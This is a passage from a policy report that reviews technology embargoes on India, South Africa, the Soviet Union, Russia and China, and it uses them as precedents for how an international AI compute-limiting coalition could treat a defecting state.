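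An Indian-made engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* puts the delay at two decades and largely blames the American intervention, but other causes probably contributed. Late in 1994 Indian police arrested Nambi Narayanan, a leading engineer on the project, on false spying charges, and Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* treats this as a major setback too. India might also have needed years to master the engine even with Russian help.

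India's substitute could put a two-tonne satellite into orbit, but communications satellites had grown heavier in the meantime. In December 2014 India still paid for a European rocket to launch a 3.2-tonne satellite. A larger Indian rocket launched a satellite of similar weight in 2017.

The delay did not help limit India's missiles. An engine that takes days to fuel is nearly useless in a weapon that has to be ready at short notice, according to The Wire Science. No country has fielded a missile with such an engine. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and India tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometers in 2012, two years before the cryogenic engine worked.

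### South African weapons and coal fuel

In 1963, the UN Security Council asked states to stop selling arms to South Africa because of apartheid, the country's system of white minority rule and racial segregation. The embargo became mandatory only in 1977. South Africa used the 14 years in between to prepare by buying manufacturing licenses from Western companies, creating the state arms maker Armscor and learning to assemble French and Italian aircraft.

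By the late 1980s Armscor employed nearly 20,000 people, its contractors employed perhaps 100,000 more on arms work, and its exports earned close to $1 billion a year, according to the CIA's *South Africa’s Defense Industry* (1989). The country was almost self-sufficient in small arms and ammunition. It also made two of the world's best howitzers, which drew heavily on a Belgian design.

Aircraft were much harder. Armscor rebuilt its French Mirage III fighters with new wings and electronics but had to keep an old engine. By the CIA's figures, the best version produced about 0.53 pounds of thrust for each pound of weight, compared with 0.79 for the Soviet MiG-23s that Cuban and Angolan pilots were flying in Angola. The South African air force kept the rebuilt fighters out of that war. Armscor planned a new fighter, but only five countries had made high-performance jet engines, and none would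 openly sell Armscor one. South Africa cancelled the project in 1991.

Much of the problem was the size of the market, *Q* in the break-even formula. South Africa's manufacturing output was $13 billion a year, against $30 billion in South Korea and $200 billion in West Germany, so it had to spread the cost of a complex weapon over very few units. Skilled workers made up only 9 percent of the workforce, largely because the government gave black South Africans an inferior education.

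The CIA listed these military weaknesses, along with the cost of the fighting, among the main reasons South Africa accepted a peace settlement in 1988. The settlement took South African forces out of Angola and led to Namibia's independence. The arms embargo therefore had a political effect eleven years after it became mandatory, because there were weapons South Africa could not replace.

Oil was easier to replace, though doing so was expensive. South Africa has plenty of coal, and its state company Sasol had been making motor fuel from it since the 1950s, using a process that German chemists had invented in the 1920s. After Arab states stopped selling it oil in 1973, the government decided to build a much larger plant, and it ordered another when Iran cut off supplies in 1979. The two plants cost $3.2 billion and $4.2 billion and were expected to meet almost half of the country's demand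 for liquid fuel, according to a report from the time reproduced by South African History Online. In 1988 they supplied 27 percent, according to Daily Investor's *Vital South African industry disappearing in front of everyone's eyes*. South Africa still had to import most of the rest through middlemen, who charged a premium.

A rough calculation shows why fuel made from coal needed protection. If the first of the two plants made 50,000 barrels a day and paid 10 percent a year for its capital, that would have added about $17.50 to the cost of each barrel, before any coal or wages. In 1986 the world oil price fell below $15. The government compensated Sasol when oil was cheap, and these payments lasted until 1999, five years after apartheid ended (Mail & Guardian). IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa’s Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) found that Sasol was still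 unprofitable at low oil prices and still drew subsidies.

### Six bombs

South Africa began its enrichment program in the 1960s, before anyone had cut off its nuclear supplies, so the program does not fit the usual pattern of an embargo leading to a substitute. Its scientists blew uranium gas mixed with hydrogen into a small stationary tube at high speed. The gas spun, and the heavier uranium-238 tended to move outward, as it does in a centrifuge. The method worked in the laboratory by 1967, and a pilot plant, the Y-Plant, produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978.

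The process was less efficient and more expensive than ordinary centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the Y-Plant could make enough uranium for roughly one bomb a year, and that it never reached its designed output. South Africa imported valves and instruments through roundabout routes. When it could not buy a seal for the compressor shafts, its engineers eventually made their own. The process was crude, but the government needed only a few bombs of a simple type that the United States had used in 1945.

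The United States began pressing South Africa over its nuclear program in 1975, when it stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States in August. The United States threatened serious consequences, and France threatened to withhold fuel from the power station it was building near Cape Town. South Africa closed the site but continued the program in secret. It had a first device by the end of 1979 and six bombs by 1989.

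South Africa's leaders believed these threats, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of their nuclear decisions that draws on government records. But they doubted that giving up the bomb would end the punishment, because most of the sanctions were also about apartheid. The title comes from Andre Buys, an engineer who later led work on nuclear strategy at Armscor. He reasoned that if South Africa was going to suffer anyway, it might as well have the weapons.

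In September 1985, as foreign banks were calling in their loans, South Africa's president and senior ministers met to review the nuclear program. They limited it to seven weapons and dropped plans to make plutonium, but approved 36 million rand for new and improved facilities, more than three times the program's annual budget earlier in the decade. In 1986 the US Congress combined its demands on apartheid and nuclear inspections in a single sanctions law. An American envoy told the country's foreign minister that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not be enough to end the broader sanctions.

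F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered the bombs dismantled that November. He also meant to negotiate an end to apartheid, and he knew sanctions would continue unless he did both. South Africa joined the treaty on July 10, 1991, and President Bush lifted the main American sanctions the same day. De Klerk did not reveal the arsenal until 1993.

Sanctions were part of De Klerk's reasoning. At a cabinet meeting in December 1989 he said that South Africa could hold out for another ten or fifteen years but should negotiate before it had to yield. Other causes were probably more important. Cuban troops had agreed to leave Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and white leaders did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. *Sanctions on South Africa* concludes that sanctions probably played a very small and mainly psychological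 role in ending apartheid. That may understate their effect, given how often De Klerk's government discussed debt and isolation. But sanctions had hurt since 1985 without changing nuclear policy, and the policy changed within weeks of De Klerk taking office. The prospect of relief made disarmament more attractive once he had decided to give up white rule.

An AI coalition could repeat the mistake of combining its demands. If its members were already sanctioning a defector over human rights or a war, the defector would get little sanctions relief for closing its frontier project, and its leaders might reason as Buys did.

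### When substitution works

| Technology | Delay | Extra cost | Quality of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian power reactors | about 5 years on the first | no reliable total | sound but small, and short of uranium |
| Indian supercomputers | about 3 years | about a quarter on the first machine | good for some problems, with foreign chips |
| Indian rocket engine | up to 20 years | an engine program plus foreign launches | worked, but for lighter satellites |
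| South African artillery | short | partly recovered through exports | among the best in the world |
| South African fighters | never finished | too high to continue | old aircraft with weak engines |
| South African coal fuel | about 7 years | $7.4 billion and decades of subsidy | as good as ordinary fuel, but too little of it |
| South African enrichment | 11 years from laboratory to bomb material | high, exact figure unknown | enough for about one bomb a year |

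The successful substitutes copied technology that others had already made to work, often decades earlier. The standard they had to meet also didn't change. A bomb of a 1945 design was just as destructive in 1989, and fuel from coal runs an engine as well as fuel from oil. A fighter, by contrast, has to beat whatever the enemy is flying that year.

The cost of being late depends on how fast the frontier moves. If the best available performance doubles every *d* years, a substitute that matches today's best but arrives *n* years from now will be behind by a factor of

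2^(*n*/*d*)

With a doubling every two years, a three-year delay leaves the latecomer behind by a factor of 2.8, and a twenty-year delay by a factor of about 1,000. India could wait twenty years for a rocket engine because the basic design had changed little since the first one flew in 1963. A state that took twenty years to replace the chips it needed for frontier AI would have no frontier project in the meantime.

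Both governments also needed patience. They kept paying through failures and recessions, and neither had to show a profit. South Africa's fighter suggests that patience is not enough when a product needs many specialized suppliers and the home market is small. A defecting state with a large market could spread the cost over many more buyers, as China is trying to do with chips.

The PARAM is the most encouraging precedent for a defector, since C-DAC produced a useful supercomputer in three years from parts anyone could buy. The MIRI draft would block much of that route by controlling sales of ordinary chips as well as AI chips. But a rule that broad would give every carmaker and electronics company in the defecting state a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. Those purchases would provide the guaranteed demand that Armscor never had for its jet engines.

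## Technology denial against the Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union had a far larger military budget than India or South Africa, many more engineers, and an intelligence service that could steal technology the engineers could not make. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to it for about forty years. In 2022 they imposed broad restrictions on Russia, and the experience of Russian AI companies since then is the closest existing test of a near-total chip embargo on a large country.

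### How CoCom worked

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Their officials met in Paris and kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Members argued most about the industrial list, because it covered dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) such as computers, telephone equipment and metalworking machines. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc needed the others' consent.

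CoCom had no treaty binding its members, and the CIA described it as a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law. Each government therefore enforced the lists through its own customs officers and courts.

CoCom denied the Soviet Union technology. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO had decided to rely on better technology rather than match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of soldiers and tanks, so it had a technological lead to protect.

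In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the controls. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that built submarines. Lind and Mastanduno recount in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study in the *Texas National Security Review*, that Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers away until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment. The French government later excused those sales by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

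American officials uncovered the sale in the mid-1980s and blamed it for submarines that NATO could no longer track. The machines probably helped, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Congress barred the companies responsible from the American market for three years.

Each sale gave the next company a reason to sell. A coalition controlling AI hardware would face this problem less where there is a single supplier, such as ASML, than in memory chips or servers, where a company that refused a forbidden sale could lose it to a rival.

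### Theft, copying and the size of the lead

By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology, some sixty of them from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director estimated that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Soviet Union also bought a lot of technology legally. CoCom's members approved thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s, when relations were better. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably made Soviet missiles more accurate.

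Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped sustain an American lead of two to five years. Using KGB documents that a Soviet officer had passed to French intelligence, the Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Its figure for the 1970s is at least twice Mountain's, perhaps because the two estimates covered different products. Neither estimate shows how much of the lead was due to the controls rather than other causes.

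Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held back the country's technology more than Western export controls did. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology could make them miss those quotas. Military laboratories had the best people and equipment but passed little on to civilian industry. Soviet chipmakers copied American designs, but by the time they had reproduced one, American companies had moved on to newer designs.

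This argument is persuasive for factories but much less so for finished goods. A ministry that could have bought American computers freely would not have needed to learn to make them. CoCom also made absorption harder, because smuggled machines came without spare parts or visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book is a leading study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power, and the evidence does not support a much firmer conclusion.

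The Soviet Union had difficulty absorbing technology, but that difficulty might not carry over to AI. A stolen chip design is useful only to someone with a suitable factory, whereas a stolen AI model can run immediately on any adequate set of chips. A defecting state with poor factories and good hackers could therefore benefit more from theft than the Soviet Union did.

### Growing lists and quarrelling allies

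In Lind and Mastanduno's account, CoCom's control lists grew, controlled goods leaked, and its members disagreed. They expect the same problems in controls on China. The lists grew partly because almost anything that strengthens a country's economy can also strengthen its army. The Bucy Report, an American government study of 1976, recommended controlling know-how more than products. It favored controls even on ordinary business computers because they would teach Soviet users about advanced technology. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controls for personal computers that, as *The Economist* put it, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

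Political pressure added items to the list of controlled exports. Trucks from a Soviet plant with Western equipment carried troops into Afghanistan in 1979, and members of Congress raised this with officials. U.S. presidents also tightened or relaxed controls to punish or reward Soviet behavior, although the other countries in CoCom had agreed only to a military embargo.

The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration banned sales of equipment for the pipeline. In 1982 it extended the ban to European companies that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the ban, and the United States withdrew it that November.

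MIRI's draft would start with a longer control list than CoCom's critics wanted, because it covers ordinary chips and AI research from the beginning. Members would have fewer gaps to close later, but more civilian trade to disagree about.

Lind and Mastanduno consider China a harder target than the Soviet Union. Its companies compete on world markets and have absorbed foreign technology well, for example in solar panels and batteries. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate. European governments do not fear an attack by China as they feared one by the Soviet Union. Because no standing committee coordinates the controls on China, Chinese companies have stockpiled equipment after the United States announced restrictions and before its allies matched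 them.

These are good reasons to doubt a coalition against China. In MIRI's preferred version, China belongs to the coalition, and its trade would add to the pressure on states outside it.

### Sanctions on Russia since 2022

For months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies warned of severe sanctions, but the threat did not deter the invasion. They then froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network and banned sales of advanced chips to Russia. The European Union stopped buying most Russian oil. By 2025, governments had imposed more than 20,000 sanctions on Russian people, companies, ships and aircraft, according to the data company Castellum.AI.

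In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by a little over 1 percent, then grew by more than 4 percent in each of the next two years, and by about 1 percent in 2025. Much of the growth came from military spending, so the figures overstate Russians' living standards. In 2026 growth slowed from 1.3 percent in the second quarter to 1.0 percent in the third, according to the KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026). Inflation was 6.9 percent in October, and the central bank's interest rate was 14 percent.

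Russia's oil income rose even as its economy slowed. It earned $21.1 billion from oil exports in October 2026, up from $17.5 billion in September, because its average export price had reached $102.70 a barrel. Buyers still got a discount of $22.30 a barrel, which at 6.8 million barrels a day cost Russia about $4.7 billion over the month, or 18 percent of what full-price sales would have brought in. Sanctions cause part of this loss, because buyers want compensation for the risk. But the average price rose by more than $10 between September and October alone, which brought in almost half as much as the discount cost.

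A "shadow fleet" of tankers, many of them old and obscurely owned, carried 67 percent of Russia's seaborne oil that month. The KSE Institute also reports that the government's oil and gas revenues fell by 14 percent in the first ten months of the year, despite high prices. The main reason was larger payments to refiners for keeping fuel cheap at home.

Ukrainian attacks seem to have done more than sanctions to slow Russia's economic growth recently. Charter'97's *Russia's Economy Is Beginning To Stall Due To Ukrainian Attacks* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says oil refining has fallen by 18 percent and lower oil shipments took 0.7 percentage points off growth. Russia was still fighting in November 2026, nearly five years after it invaded Ukraine.

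The economist Robin Brooks expected sanctions to force Russia out of Ukraine quickly. In *Russia After Five Years of War*, Brooks (2026) blames their failure on Western governments' decision not to block Russian oil exports, which they made for fear of sharply raising the world oil price. He is convinced that a blockade would have ended the war quickly. He is probably right that the sanctions left Russia its most important source of income. It is less clear that a blockade would have had the effect he claims, since Iran lost most of its oil exports in 2019 and responded by expanding its nuclear program.

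### Chips through third countries

Russia's factories mass-produce chips at 90 to 180 nanometers, according to 虎嗅网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese article on Russian AI. Leading companies introduced that technology between about 1999 and 2004. Russia therefore has to import more advanced chips, and since 2022 it has done so through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Russia imported $1.7 billion of chips in the first nine months of 2023, according to customs data analyzed by Bloomberg. More than half came from American and European companies.

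Getting around export controls is expensive for Russia. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72 percent relative to other buyers'.

The effect of such a premium depends on what the buyer is making. A 72 percent premium adds about 7 percent to the cost of a missile if imported parts are a tenth of that cost, and 36 percent to the cost of a data center if chips are half. The premium would therefore raise the cost of AI more than that of missiles, though a determined government could still pay it.

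Sanctions hurt Russia's civilian industry first. Car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022 as foreign manufacturers left and parts ran out, and the largest carmaker sold some models without airbags. Weapons factories kept working because the government gave them priority. A state that defected from an AI regime could likewise take chips from banks and universities for its frontier project.

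In December 2023 the United States threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, which raised costs further but did not stop the trade.

### Russian AI under the chip embargo

The two leading companies in Russian AI are Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which the state controls, and Yandex, its largest internet company. Sberbank released its GigaChat 4 model in November 2026. The model has 708 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone may download and use it (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). Sberbank told the Russian technology site CNews that the model can plan a task, carry it out and correct its mistakes over several hours (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026).

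Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sberbank, said in October that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve months behind the best American ones, and he blamed access to chips (Фещук, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, also put the gap with China at six months and feared it would persist (Говорит Москва, *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*). Yandex's director of AI development expects unequal access to computing power to leave Russia further behind (BFM.ru, *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*, 2026).

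Sberbank sells these models, so it has a reason to make the gap look small. Russian businesses are also turning to Chinese models, which cost less and can run on Russian servers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). The chip embargo does not keep Russia from using good AI models that others publish.

Russia's stock of chips is small. Its supercomputers for training AI date from before the war and use older Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Yandex's three listed machines and Sberbank's newest have about 4,500 Nvidia A100s between them, each roughly a third as fast as an H100. American companies were building clusters of more than 100,000 H100s by 2024.

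More chips have probably arrived in secret. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported trade records showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server of that model holds eight top processors, such as H100s, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900. If all of them reached AI developers, they would provide about six times the computing power of the machines on the public lists. No public record shows who received them or whether they work. AsiaOne reports that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of American training chips, which may be true of legal trade, or of the period since these shipments.

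Russia's other routes to advanced computing power remain uncertain. Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss buying its most advanced chips, but the talks were inconclusive. After Ukrainian drones attacked data centers in Russia, Vladimir Putin signed a new decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. In neighboring Kazakhstan, where many Russian companies operate freely, the financial group Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Its founder has given up his Russian citizenship and his business in Russia, and there is no evidence that he plans to rent the servers to Russian developers. Still, a coalition would have to monitor server rentals as closely as chip shipments.

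### Chips, emigration and money

Chip restrictions are only one of several constraints on Russian AI. Νιάκα (2026), in *Η Ρωσία ονειρεύεται την AI του μέλλοντος*, also lists the departure of specialists and high military spending.

Russia was behind before the embargo could have had much effect. In June 2022 Yandex published a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 800 A100s, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameter counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that Russia trailed by around two years when it could still buy any chip it could afford. If Frolov's figure of twelve months is right, the lag has become shorter under sanctions. The most likely explanation is that developers can now learn from many published models, many of them Chinese. But AI now advances much more in a year than it did in 2022, so Russia could be further behind in ability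 despite the shorter lag.

Russia also lost people to emigration who might have narrowed the gap. Its digital development minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 technology workers, a tenth of the total, had left that year, though most still worked for Russian companies. Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian business in 2024 and kept around 1,300 employees abroad as a new company, Nebius. Nebius grew fast, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of computing capacity from it. The former Yandex engineers did far better once they had Nvidia chips and Western capital, but they gained both together, so their success doesn't show which shortage was holding Russia back.

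Investment in Russia is small by comparison. Experts put the cost of developing Sberbank's new model at 4 to 6 billion rubles, or about $50 million to $70 million, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). Microsoft's contract with Nebius is worth about 250 times the higher figure. The Russian-language market is also fairly small, and a company that borrows at around 14 percent needs its data center to be very profitable.

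Sberbank could afford to spend much more. Its profit in 2024 was about 1.6 trillion rubles (around $19 billion), and 100,000 H100s would cost a sixth of that at 2025 prices. The embargo therefore probably explains part of the low spending, since a bank has no reason to budget for chips that nobody will sell it. Before 2022, low investment was probably the main constraint on Russian AI. Since then, the shortage of chips has limited Sberbank more than low investment has, and emigration has made both problems worse by an amount nobody has measured.

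### Coercing a great power and slowing it down

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia gave up anything it considered vital because of sanctions. The Soviet army stayed in Afghanistan until 1989, and Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine. The chip embargo has not reduced Russia's interest in AI. A new law puts Russian models under state control, and the government wants to sell the same approach abroad as "sovereign AI", according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

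The coalition limited the harm its sanctions did to Russia (*h* in the inequality for deterrence) because it feared high oil prices. It will face the same constraint against any defector that sells something its voters would miss, as large economies usually do. Putin also had reason to discount the threat of sanctions in 2022, because Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had brought much milder ones.

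Technology denial kept the Soviet Union some years behind in electronics, and it has probably kept Russia from training models as large as the American and Chinese ones. But CoCom's export controls protected a lead that Western companies kept extending. Members of an AI regime would keep their own models below a limit, so a defector one year behind could overtake them. The defector would progress more slowly without new foreign models to learn from, but it would need only a small advance to pass the limit.

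Russia may already have enough chips to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft. At the rate used earlier for H100s, the 4,500 or so A100s in the listed machines could perform that many operations in about eight days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of that speed, so three weeks is more realistic. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same machines for more than five years, but the servers from India, if they work, would cut that to about nine months. An embargo on new chips can therefore limit the size of Russia's training runs, but keeping those runs under the limit would require removing or monitoring the chips it already has. Russia would have to agree to that, so coercion would still be needed.

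The embargo on Russia also depends on China. If Gref's talks had succeeded, Sberbank might now have a large supply of chips that American export controls could not stop. The reasons the talks failed are not public. China may have had too few advanced chips to spare, or it may have wanted to avoid secondary sanctions. If the reason was a shortage, the coalition has much less time than if it was fear of sanctions, because the shortage will end as Chinese factories expand.

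## China's chip industry under export controls since 2019

China's ability to supply AI chips to a defector such as Russia depends on factories that the United States has been trying to hold back since 2019. China has a huge market, ample state funding and many good engineers, so its chip industry is a hard test of how long export controls can keep working.

### Controls on Huawei and on chipmaking tools

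In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, on its Entity List, which meant American companies needed a license to sell to it. But Huawei designed its own phone processors and TSMC made them in Taiwan, so the listing did not stop the supply. In May 2020 the department claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools or software, which every advanced factory needs. In August it extended the rule to almost any chip sold to Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping in September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand to keep Honor in business.

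Meanwhile the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, had ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let the export license lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered such a machine to China. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. That month SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote to the board that development of its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes was waiting only for the EUV machine. (These names no longer measure anything on the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same space.)

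The October 2022 rules controlled technologies for China as a whole. They required licenses for powerful AI chips, for tools to make logic chips at about 16 nanometers or better, and for tools to make advanced memory. They also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply many of the tools, did not introduce their own restrictions until July and September 2023. In October 2023 the United States closed gaps in the chip thresholds and added equipment to the controls.

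Chinese factories used the delay to stock up on older lithography machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2024. In December 2024, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), along with more tools and 140 more companies. Chinese companies had also stocked up on foreign HBM, buying about 13 million stacks in the preceding months, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

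Huawei also got around the 2020 rule. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. The Decoder cites an estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon that do a processor's calculations. In January 2025 the United States responded by requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise.

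A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 left chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The change applies to designers in countries that need a license for AI chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it can also apply based on where a designer's parent company is located, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by opening a design office elsewhere. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers.

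Washington has loosened other controls. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to companies that listed firms own, but suspended the change that November. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). A listed company can therefore still buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list.

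The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is the largest change under discussion. It would cover immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that Chinese factories rely on, and would stop suppliers from servicing machines already in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies. The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government opposes it, and Congress may postpone it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

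### Logic chips without EUV

The smallest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*k* × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and *k* depends on the process and is around 0.3. An immersion DUV machine has a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an *NA* of 1.35, so its limit is about 43 nanometers. An EUV machine has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and an *NA* of 0.33, so its limit is about 12 nanometers.

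SMIC gets below the DUV limit by splitting one layer of the circuit among several exposures, which must line up to within a few nanometers. It used this method to make a 7-nanometer processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, five years after TSMC's first 7-nanometer chips. But each extra exposure takes machine time and makes defects more likely.

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. Epoch AI puts the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips at 224 million and expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense through 2030. These figures are fairly reliable because laboratories can buy a phone and examine its processor. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports that one such examination also found a large gap in energy efficiency.

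SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, is much less certain. SMIC does not publish it, and most outside figures are guesses. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the yield is

*e*^(−*D* × *A*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70 percent of SMIC's phone processors work, each 137 square millimeters in area. At the same defect rate, only about 18 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, the size Huawei used in its main AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C. Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimeters for this year's Ascend 950, which would raise the yield to about 35 percent. The smaller dies hold less computing power each, but about twice as much of every wafer is usable.

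Estimates of SMIC's capacity are hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers or better in 2026, which it called a conservative estimate. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. At a 35 percent yield, about 50 of those are good, enough for 25 two-die Ascend processors, so a month's wafers would supply 1.5 million Ascends. Yet Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's limited 7-nanometer capacity. Phone processors take some of the wafers, but SMIC's real yield or capacity is probably also well below these figures.

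SMIC also produces chips slowly. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

### Huawei's AI processors

Epoch AI compares the best version of the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300, and the two companies' total output in 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one processor, low-precision arithmetic | 2 quadrillion operations a second | 13.5 quadrillion |
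| Memory bandwidth of one processor | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Price | about $20,000 (assumed) | about $40,000 |
| Processors made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's best AI processor is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei is more competitive for work that depends on memory bandwidth, where the two processors in the table offer the same value for money if the assumed price is right. It also joins far more processors into one system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for the weakness of each processor.

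Huawei's total output of computing power is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent using the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei. The chip speeds are the most certain part of the comparison because they come from the companies' own specifications. But Huawei's chips probably perform below specification in practice, since its software is less mature. Huawei engineers tried to help the Chinese company DeepSeek train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training run.

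The number of processors is much less certain. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including stock it already held, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. At two dies per processor, that is at most 800,000 processors, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* reports more optimistic market expectations that capacity for the newest Ascends could rise from tens of thousands a month to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand. A fund manager cited those figures to explain a rise in share prices, so they are weak evidence of output.

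### Memory is the tightest limit

The main Chinese producer of HBM, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is about two generations behind the leading South Korean companies and only recently began mass-producing it. Of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Half of the total use a different, slower kind of memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that Huawei bought before the 2024 rule. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

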